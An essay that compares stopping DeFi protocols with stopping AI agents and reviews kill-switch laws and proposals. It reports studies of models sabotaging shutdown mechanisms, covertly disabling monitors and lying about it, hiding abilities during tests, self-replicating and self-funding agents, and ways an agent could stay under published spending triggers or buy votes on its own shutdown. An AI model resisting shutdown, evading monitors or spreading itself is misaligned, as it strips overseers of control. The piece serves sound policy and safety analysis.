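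The rule causes a needless pause whenever responders can't dismiss a false alarm in time. That may be acceptable for an internal test, which has no customers, but much less so for a model that hospitals or banks rely on. Thirty minutes is also about how long DeFi keyholders typically needed to contain an attack after an alert, and agents can do a lot of damage in that time. Most importantly, the rule depends on an alarm reaching OpenAI, and in July it was Hugging Face that noticed the intrusion.

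### A narrow order that stopped everyone

A month before the attack, the US government had caused two models in ordinary use to be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

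On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders. In Elem and Talmon's terms, the government ordered a freeze of certain accounts, but the result was a pause of the whole system.

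Perez reports that the government's evidence was a demonstrated way around the filters, but that the government published neither the order nor a specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented very little, but outsiders could not check either side's claim without the evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

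The return was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a new filter against the demonstrated method, the government validated it, and the company restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July. Anthropic and the government worked this out without a statute defining what a fix had to achieve or who should approve it. With a different company or a less cooperative official, there might have been no way to restore access.

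### What the rules say

The government used export controls in June, and Hugging Face defended its own systems in July. Neither stop relied on a law about stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system that is already running. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

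Two American proposals would go further: a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and recommendations that California published in November 2026. The table compares them with two enacted laws and the June order.

| | Who decides | On what evidence | How narrowly | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to Anthropic | Commerce Department | A demonstrated way around the filters | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Anthropic, after the government validated its fix |
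| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system, or the business using it | Their own judgement of the risk | One system, or one business's use of it | No rule |
| South Korea's informatisation law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Emergency shutdown of a service | No rule |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | In proportion to the incident | No rule |
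| California's proposal | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat | The order ends once the imminent danger has passed |

Company policies fill little of this gap. Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development or deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model before release, but neither deals with a model already running. A pause can also be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued the rest of the development.

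### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, broadly those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This must halt the system in a safe state, a term the law does not define. The business using the system assigns someone to oversee it, and that person may press the button. The business must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. But the developer writes the instructions, and the business usually cannot inspect the model, so it may have little information for judging that risk.

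Public authorities can order a developer to withdraw or recall an AI system, but they cannot shut it down themselves. If the system breaks the rules, the developer can have up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to a system that makes biased decisions for months than to an agent whose attack has to be stopped the same day.

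The stop-button duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A single button also works only if there is one thing to stop. Suppose a company uses an agent to order supplies. The agent's program runs on a rented server, sends questions to a model on another firm's servers, and places orders through several suppliers' websites. If the model's owner switches it off, orders the agent has already placed may still go through. If one supplier blocks the agent, its program may try another. If the cloud company shuts down the rented server, somebody can start the program elsewhere.

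Perez lists six places where someone could intervene to stop an AI agent, including the processors and the power supply. No law in force covers intervention at the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for stopping an agent at several places at once. He wants the law to let an agency order the firms that control this infrastructure to interrupt a specified activity. Each order would state the conditions for resuming the activity and would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. He also wants stop commands authenticated, because otherwise anyone able to impersonate an official could take over the switch.

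The EU's Data Act requires smart contracts to be interruptible only if they are used for data sharing, so the requirement would not apply to a lending protocol such as Aave. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the requirement as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

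Under the American bill, the government would issue an order and the company would carry it out itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company would have to remain able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill also lists milder measures for the government to consider when writing the rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

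The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

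Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. This criticism is fair for the second kind of incident, but the other three can occur before anybody is hurt. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could include a shopping agent that a fraudulent website has tricked into buying the wrong thing. The main protection against a drastic response to a trivial fault is the requirement that the order be proportionate.

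The bill's definitions would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although press accounts link the two. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test with an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, but the model would still have been unreleased. The mismatch is easier to understand given that a draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack can't have shaped that draft, though it may have helped the bill get attention.

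The bill also covers only the largest companies. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, which would stay in force during the review. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no procedure for showing that a fault has been repaired. Anthropic took more than two weeks to restore access to its models in June. Under the bill, a company that needed that long would have missed the deadline for reconsideration and would have to rely on the court or the secretary's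 discretion to lift the order.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to speed up a separate bill by Senator John Kennedy, according to Mark's blog post *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). A third proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would let the government act before an incident happened, but it would have to rely on a forecast.

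### California's proposal

California's recommendations come from a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it in September, two years after vetoing a bill that would have required a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That bill addressed the harm a shutdown could cause more carefully than most later rules do, because it would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

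Under the new proposal, the developer would have to act first. The state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain a serious danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The state's order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

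This is the only American proposal here with a rule for ending a stop, but the rule is incomplete. "Once the danger has passed" is easy to apply when a company has blocked a known fault. It is much harder to apply when officials ordered the stop because the model might be escaping human control, since good behaviour during a shutdown doesn't show how the model will behave after it restarts. A staged return, like Anthropic's in June, would provide some evidence at each step.

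California also pays more attention to whether a stop would work. Companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering training runs and agents as well as public access. Independent bodies would regularly test these plans and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are difficult to disable. An order to the developer would do little about those copies.

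How well officials decide whether to stop an AI system would depend on what they know. California wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and licensed auditors to give regulators their unredacted findings. But auditors who depend on AI companies for work may be reluctant to report bad news. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. None of this is binding, and the earliest legislators could introduce bills is 7 December.

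## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not

Officials who used the powers in the American bills could draw on very little experience of stopping AI agents. There is more experience of stopping DeFi protocols, which people have done in public for ten years. The more closely an agent resembles a smart contract, the more of that experience is relevant.

### The two kinds of system compared

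| Property | DeFi protocol | AI agent | Effect on the DeFi lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Often a single transaction, over in seconds | A single payment or deletion, or a slow drift over many steps | Strengthens the case for automatic limits on single actions, weakens it for drift |
| Visibility | Public ledger that anyone can watch | Private logs, usually held by the developer or user | Strengthens the lesson about detection |
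| Places to stop | Few: the contract, token issuers and validators | Many: the model, its program, the server and every outside account | Weakens lessons that rely on a single switch |
| Response to a stop | None from the contract, though a thief may respond | The agent may work around the stop | Weakens most lessons |
| Reversibility | Final, apart from occasional recoveries | Varies: a bank may reverse a payment, but nobody can recall leaked data | Weakens the need for haste where someone can undo the action |
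| Bystanders | Other users of the protocol or blockchain | Everyone who relies on the same model or service | Strengthens the case for narrow stops |
| Past cases | 52 interventions with verified details | Few that involve software agents | Weakens any numerical comparison |

An agent can do harm as quickly as a DeFi thief. Perez describes a scenario in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. But agents can also go wrong gradually, through small steps that each look sensible, which gives a monitor more evidence to examine. In a study he cites, a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step took ten seconds, that would leave 37 seconds, enough for software to pause the agent but not for a person to read the log and decide whether to pause it. Such a monitor's usefulness also depends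 on how often it flags harmless steps.

Private logs make it harder for outsiders to help. During the Chainflip theft, a security firm could publish details because the ledger was public. Outsiders usually notice an AI agent only by its effects, as Hugging Face did. An agent's logs may also be less trustworthy than a blockchain ledger, where thieves can hide their identity but can't delete their transactions. Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled the mechanisms that monitored them, then denied it when asked.

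Access is easier to cut off on ordinary online services than on blockchains. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts the access keys for ordinary services, which carry limited permissions, with the private keys that sign blockchain transactions. A service can revoke an access key, but a private key gives control to whoever holds it, which is why Chainflip could not lock the thief out of its old Bitcoin addresses. The paper also describes ordinary services as reversible, but its example is a weather service, where mistakes do little harm. An agent's actions on ordinary services can also be irreversible, such as when it emails a confidential file to the wrong person.

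The shortage of past cases doesn't show that agents are safe. Perez mentions an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that more capable systems may produce fewer warning incidents, because they can better predict which misbehaviour people would catch. If so, a long period without incidents would be weak evidence that kill switches are unnecessary, much as years of safe operation were weak evidence that Balancer's old pools were secure.

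### Whether resistance breaks the comparison

One objection to the whole comparison is that an agent may resist being stopped. Perez points out that the law has always had to account for people who resist, but not for machines that do. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, planned the scheme to cheat emissions tests with its cars. An agent could work against its own off switch without anyone planning it.

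In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving those instructions to the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over user messages, made most models more likely to resist.

These situations were artificial, and the models may have detected that they were being tested. Perez contrasts them with a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, in which agents misbehaved about 16% of the time to avoid shutdown and 26% of the time to save themselves effort. This suggests that cutting corners is a more common problem than resisting shutdown, though even 16% would be far too high if the attempts succeeded.

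DeFi teams have also faced intelligent opponents. Sonic's thief found a way around the freeze, and Chainflip's apparently kept taking bitcoin after the pause. But a smart contract normally still responds to its keyholders during an attack, so pausing it can shut the thief out. With a resisting AI agent, the opponent is the system that people are trying to stop. The DeFi record is still relevant to such an agent, but the closest cases are thefts with stolen signing keys, and a pause did little against those.

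Perez also distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model can write a command to disable its shutdown script, but the command has no effect unless the program carries it out. The program is conventional software, and people can stop it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This works only if the agent's permissions don't extend to those controls, as they can when the agent has administrator access to its own server.

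### Whether detection is the main delay

In several DeFi attacks, people took longer to discover the theft than to carry out the pause. The Hugging Face attack is the best reason to expect the same with AI agents. OpenAI could switch off its agents, but it traced the attack to them only days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

The lesson about detection assumes that a switch exists. Zhou and colleagues could measure slow pauses only at protocols that had one. In the agent incidents where Perez found something missing, it was usually the technical means to stop the agent. Most of these agents were vehicles and robots, so the lesson is still plausible for software agents that a company runs on its own servers, but other agents need a switch first.

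Developers of agents can also detect a harmful action before it happens, which most DeFi teams cannot do. The program that runs the agent receives the model's request before acting on it, so it can hold a payment until somebody approves it.

People can't review everything carefully. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer would spend three hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals, and would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. If only the five payments above $1,000 needed approval, the work would take five minutes, but an agent could avoid review by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. A cap on the daily total would limit how much an agent could send this way, but it would sometimes block legitimate payments.

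### Preparing a narrow stop

Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June because it could not sort its users by nationality, which strongly supports the lesson that a narrow stop needs preparation. For an agent, this mainly means separating its permissions. If an office assistant uses separate logins for email, the calendar and invoice payments, its owner can block payments and leave the calendar running, whereas a single login would force the owner to stop the assistant completely.

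But narrow stops may protect less against an agent than against a faulty contract. A contract's fault usually lies in a particular function that experts can find in the code. An agent uses the same model for every task, so if it pays invoices dishonestly, its owner has little reason to trust it with email. It may also find a way around the stop. If the office assistant can't make a payment itself, it could email the accounts department and ask someone there to make it.

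The need for preparation carries over to AI agents, but the preference for narrow stops carries over only when people know what has gone wrong and the agent has no obvious substitute for what the stop blocks. Elem and Talmon's finding that narrow interventions did no worse than broad ones therefore shouldn't reassure anyone whose agent has a fault they don't understand.

A broad stop also takes preparation. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. A stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to cancel each of them. Stopping an agent in the middle of a job can also do damage. If it has sold a company's old supplies but not yet ordered replacements, halting it leaves the company with neither.

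### Separating the power to stop from other powers

DeFi protocols can limit the harm from a stolen key by letting its holder pause the system but not change or restart it. An incident Perez describes shows why the same limit would help with agents. A stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. If the owner's messages could only have paused the agent, the stranger would have interrupted it but not taken it over.

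Other industries also divide such powers. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This lets the people most likely to notice a danger report it without giving each of them the power to shut down the unit. An AI company could let any employee raise an alarm, let staff on duty pause the agent, and require a separate group to approve the restart.

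The best argument against separating the power to pause an agent from the power to change it is that stopping an agent sometimes requires changing it. If the agent has copied its passwords to another server, pausing the first server isn't enough, so somebody has to replace the passwords. Chainflip needed new signing keys for a similar reason. A person who could only pause the agent would have to reach a colleague while the harm continued. One solution is to let the same person revoke access in an emergency but not grant any, because revoking access can't put an impostor in control.

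Even a restricted power to pause an agent can do harm if the agent performs an essential service. Pausing an agent that monitors patients, for example, could be dangerous unless staff can take over. The power to pause would then need stronger safeguards against misuse, which would make it slower to use.

Restarting an AI agent is harder to supervise than restarting a DeFi contract. Developers can run a repaired contract on a copy of the blockchain to see whether the old attack still works. Perez cites research in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, and one demonstration in which a model hid an ability unless given a secret password. Good behaviour during a review may therefore be weak evidence that an agent is safe to restart. This is a reason to restart in stages with restricted permissions, not to let one person both stop and restart the agent. Separating those two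 powers is probably the safest of DeFi's lessons to adopt, because it limits the damage from a false command and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Publishing the criteria

Arbitrum's security council had no published rules when it took a thief's money, so users wanted some. The case for published criteria is even stronger when a decision affects a widely used AI model. In June, for example, outsiders could not judge whether the US government's order to Anthropic was justified. With published criteria, hospitals, banks and other customers would also know what kind of interruption to prepare for.

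Publishing the thresholds that trigger an intervention creates the same problem for AI agents as in DeFi, where thieves could learn how much they can take without provoking a response. An agent with web access could find the threshold, and a later model might learn it from its training data. If a company announces that it pauses any agent that spends more than $5,000 in an hour, an agent could spend $4,900 every hour, or $117,600 a day, without being paused. An agent could learn to do this in training if its developers reward it for finishing tasks without interruptions.

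Companies could instead publish the procedure and keep some triggers private. The procedure would specify who may order a stop, who may request one, how long it lasts and how to appeal. Independent inspectors could check whether the private triggers are reasonable. This gives up some accountability, because the public has to trust the inspectors, but full disclosure would make some triggers useless.

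Any list of triggers will also miss some gradual failures. Perez gives the example of an assistant that drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies stopping it. The criteria would need to cover an agent's total spending, or how far it has moved from its original instructions, as well as individual actions. Total spending is easy to calculate, but deciding how much drift to allow takes judgement, and people will sometimes disagree about it even with a written rule.

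### Rehearsing the stop

People may be more likely to use a stop switch if they are familiar with it. After the escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, when riders didn't press the stop button, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use it. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These two accidents, both reported by Perez, can't establish that the campaign was the reason, because different people were present and many had probably heard about the earlier death.

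People who know an emergency procedure don't always use it. Perez also cites aviation research on unstable landing approaches, where a pilot should abandon the landing and try again. Pilots do this in only about 3% of such approaches, although they are able and required to. Similarly, an AI company could have a tested off switch and a clear rule for using it, and an engineer might still hold off in the hope that the problem will resolve itself. A useful exercise therefore has to cover the technical procedure and also make participants decide whether to stop the system when the evidence is ambiguous and stopping has a real downside.

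The main objection to rehearsals is that an agent may not behave normally in one. A copy of a blockchain responds to a transaction exactly as the original would, but models often suspect that they are being tested. An agent that stops when told to in a rehearsal might not stop in the middle of an important task.

Rehearsals can still test the controls outside the agent. Staff can check whether alarms reach the person on duty, whether revoked passwords stop working, and whether orders the agent has already placed still go through. Sonic's failed freeze is a good argument for such tests. A successful rehearsal is better evidence about these controls than about whether the agent would obey an order to stop.

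### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

Some AI agents hold crypto wallets, trade on DeFi protocols or run partly on blockchain networks. A token freeze or a paused contract would affect these agents directly, so a DeFi intervention could itself act as their kill switch.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Bill Marino and Ari Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency makes agents harder to stop. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but a blockchain generally has no bank, and its transactions are final. An address doesn't reveal who controls it, or even whether the controller is a person. Smart contracts also pay automatically when their conditions are met, so an agent can hire people who would otherwise have no reason to trust it.

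The paper's main example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Investigators might be unable to remove the contract or trace it to the agent. Even if they found the agent and shut it down, the contract could keep taking money from new victims. This last point matters most for kill switch design, because stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the harm. The paper therefore calls for a separate switch in any contract that an agent creates.

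People already run pyramid schemes on blockchains, but Marino and Juels argue that agents add new risks because they can operate on a larger scale, make their own mistakes and acquire resources on the way to some other goal. The contract is no harder to stop when an agent wrote it. But the police can arrest a human fraudster, and the prospect of arrest may deter others. Neither arrest nor deterrence helps much if an agent started the scheme by misinterpreting an ordinary instruction.

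The documented incidents are less sinister. In one, an agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000 by mistake. A kill switch would not have helped, because the loss was complete once the payment went through. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented the loss.

That limit alone would not have been enough for another agent, AIxbt, which sent $100,000 worth of ETH to an attacker who had injected a command. The attacker could have asked for 100 separate payments of $1,000. If the agent could spend only $1,000 an hour, the theft would have taken more than four days, and the agent's owner would have had a reasonable chance to notice and use a kill switch. The owner would still need the switch because an hourly limit only slows the loss, but without that limit there might not be time to use it.

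### Agents that nobody can shut down

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that no one can shut down. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the route to such an agent into four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What it would take to stop it |
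|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with money and computing that a person supplies | End its process or revoke its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to pay its own costs | Shut down its host |
| 3 | Copy itself to new servers | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Change its own code and methods as well | Remove copies while it adapts to the countermeasures |

To reach the second level, an agent must expect to earn at least enough to cover its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues report that one agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and they mention a different system that costs about $1 an hour to run. At that price, a week would cost $168 and leave $32 for other expenses. Because the two figures come from different systems, they show only that the margin could be thin. Agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects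 in a 2025 test, though newer ones may do better. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far of agents supporting themselves for long periods.

At the third level, stopping an agent requires removing copies faster than it makes new ones. Suppose there are ten copies, and each day they create new copies equal to 50% of their number while defenders remove 40%. The population grows by 10% a day and reaches about 174 after 30 days. If defenders remove 60% instead, it shrinks by 10% a day and would probably be gone within a month. The ability to keep finding copies therefore matters more than a single quick shutdown.

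Defenders may be able to disable every copy of an agent at once by blocking a wallet or model provider account that all the copies share. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share at least some money with their developers, who would want a profit. If the agents depend on one shared wallet, the developer can stop them from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money. The developer loses that control if each copy pays its own costs from a private wallet.

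Identity checks are another obstacle to the spread of AI agents, and they work without anyone having to trigger them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes research in which models could do many parts of copying themselves to outside servers but not the whole process, partly because they had trouble verifying an identity. If that finding holds, cloud companies that verify customers' identities already limit the spread of agents. Companies that accept cryptocurrency from anonymous customers would weaken that protection.

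In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine what happens when an agent's owner dies or loses the keys. In their scenario, the agent keeps trading until it can no longer pay its costs, and anyone who sends it money later can revive it. The paper is partly fiction, but its example of Spore.fun is real. Since 2024, agents on that platform have held their own wallets, launched tokens to pay their costs and created successor agents. Such agents can run on secure hardware that generates and seals their keys, so even the people who deployed them can't extract the keys or sign transactions for them.

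Hu and Fangting describe a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir, and then look for ways to defeat it. An agent could hire people to pass the identity checks for it and become its own heir on paper. This scenario is speculative, but it identifies a real weakness in rules that require only a named owner. The owner also needs to be able to stop the agent, and someone has to check periodically that the owner still can.

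### Why issuers and validators can still intervene

Arbitrum's council, Sui's validators and the companies behind dollar-pegged tokens have all blocked or moved funds without the holder's consent, despite earlier claims that nobody could stop DeFi. People now make similar claims about AI agents on blockchains. Marino and Juels accept that token freezes, blockchain rollbacks and emergency exits in smart contracts would lessen the harms they describe, and several of their proposed defences rely on such controls.

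Issuers of dollar-pegged tokens may have particular influence over agents. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the new systems for payments between agents rely overwhelmingly on these tokens, because agents need money with a predictable value. Two issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze the tokens they issue. Hu and Fangting expect control over ownerless agents to shift to the services they use, as issuers freeze tokens, websites remove listings and oracles refuse requests.

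Freezing an agent's money does not stop the agent from running. If it has already paid for $500 of computing and uses $1 an hour, it can keep running for almost 21 days. During that time it could send messages, look for new income or attack other systems. It could also keep its savings in ETH, which no company can freeze.

A freeze also does not control the restart. In Hu and Fangting's account, a bankrupt agent resumes as soon as anyone sends it enough money to pay its costs, even if the sender does not know there was a fault. Nobody controls who may revive the agent, so it lacks the separation of powers that protects a paused DeFi protocol. A freeze would have to be combined with a stop at the server or model provider, and even then the agent could restart elsewhere if another copy had its data.

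Wider interventions could be more effective but would affect more people. If validators refuse one address, the agent can move to another unless they have also blocked its funds. Halting the whole blockchain would stop the agent from using it, but would also stop everyone else. Defenders also have to know which addresses belong to the agent, because a mistake could freeze the savings of someone who only traded with it.

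These powers make an unstoppable agent less likely but don't rule one out. They work best on an agent that keeps its money in tokens with an issuer, rents computing from companies that check identities, and has few copies. An agent designed to be hard to stop would avoid all three weaknesses, but it would then have fewer services to choose from and might struggle to pay its costs.

### Institutions, devices and votes

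Perez argues that stopping an AI system depends more on institutions than on devices. Someone needs the authority to act, evidence to justify the decision, and a way for others to challenge it. The DeFi record supports much of this. Compound knew about its bug within hours but had no authority to fix it quickly, while Arbitrum had the authority to act but no published rules for using it.

His finding that agents more often lacked the technical means suggests that better rules aren't always the first need. An institution can't stop a delivery robot that has no remote control. Better rules are probably more urgent for systems that already have a working switch, but for robots and for agents that can run on other people's servers, engineers first have to build a way to stop them.

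A more radical proposal, associated with the AI company DecideAI in 2024, is to decide by collective vote whether to trigger an AI kill switch. A company has a financial reason to keep a profitable model running, and a government might stop one for political reasons. A vote would prevent either from deciding alone. If the vote took place on a blockchain, anyone could also check the result.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers community votes on how to train AI models, which is a different question from whether to stop an agent but raises similar issues. The survey describes these votes as most promising for decisions about values, such as which principles a model should follow, and less so for technical ones. It also warns of low turnout, security flaws and vote buying. A decision to stop an agent involves both values and technical judgement. Voters can reasonably decide how much risk they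 will accept from a public AI service, but they are much less able to judge at short notice whether an unusual log entry means that an agent has escaped.

DeFi's experience suggests that votes are a poor way to respond to an emergency. They took days or weeks, and somebody bought control of Neutron's governance for $20,200. Marino and Juels list taking part in token-holder organisations as a possible use of AI agents with wallets, so an agent could in principle buy votes on its own shutdown. Giving one vote to each verified person would be safer than giving one to each token, but an agent could still pay people to vote in its favour.

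Votes could be more useful before and after an emergency than during it. Voters could choose a small council and define its powers beforehand, let the council handle the first hour, and then decide whether a pause should continue. Cutting off the agent's wallet before any vote on its future would also make it harder for the agent to buy the result, unless it had already bought the votes or had other copies with their own money.
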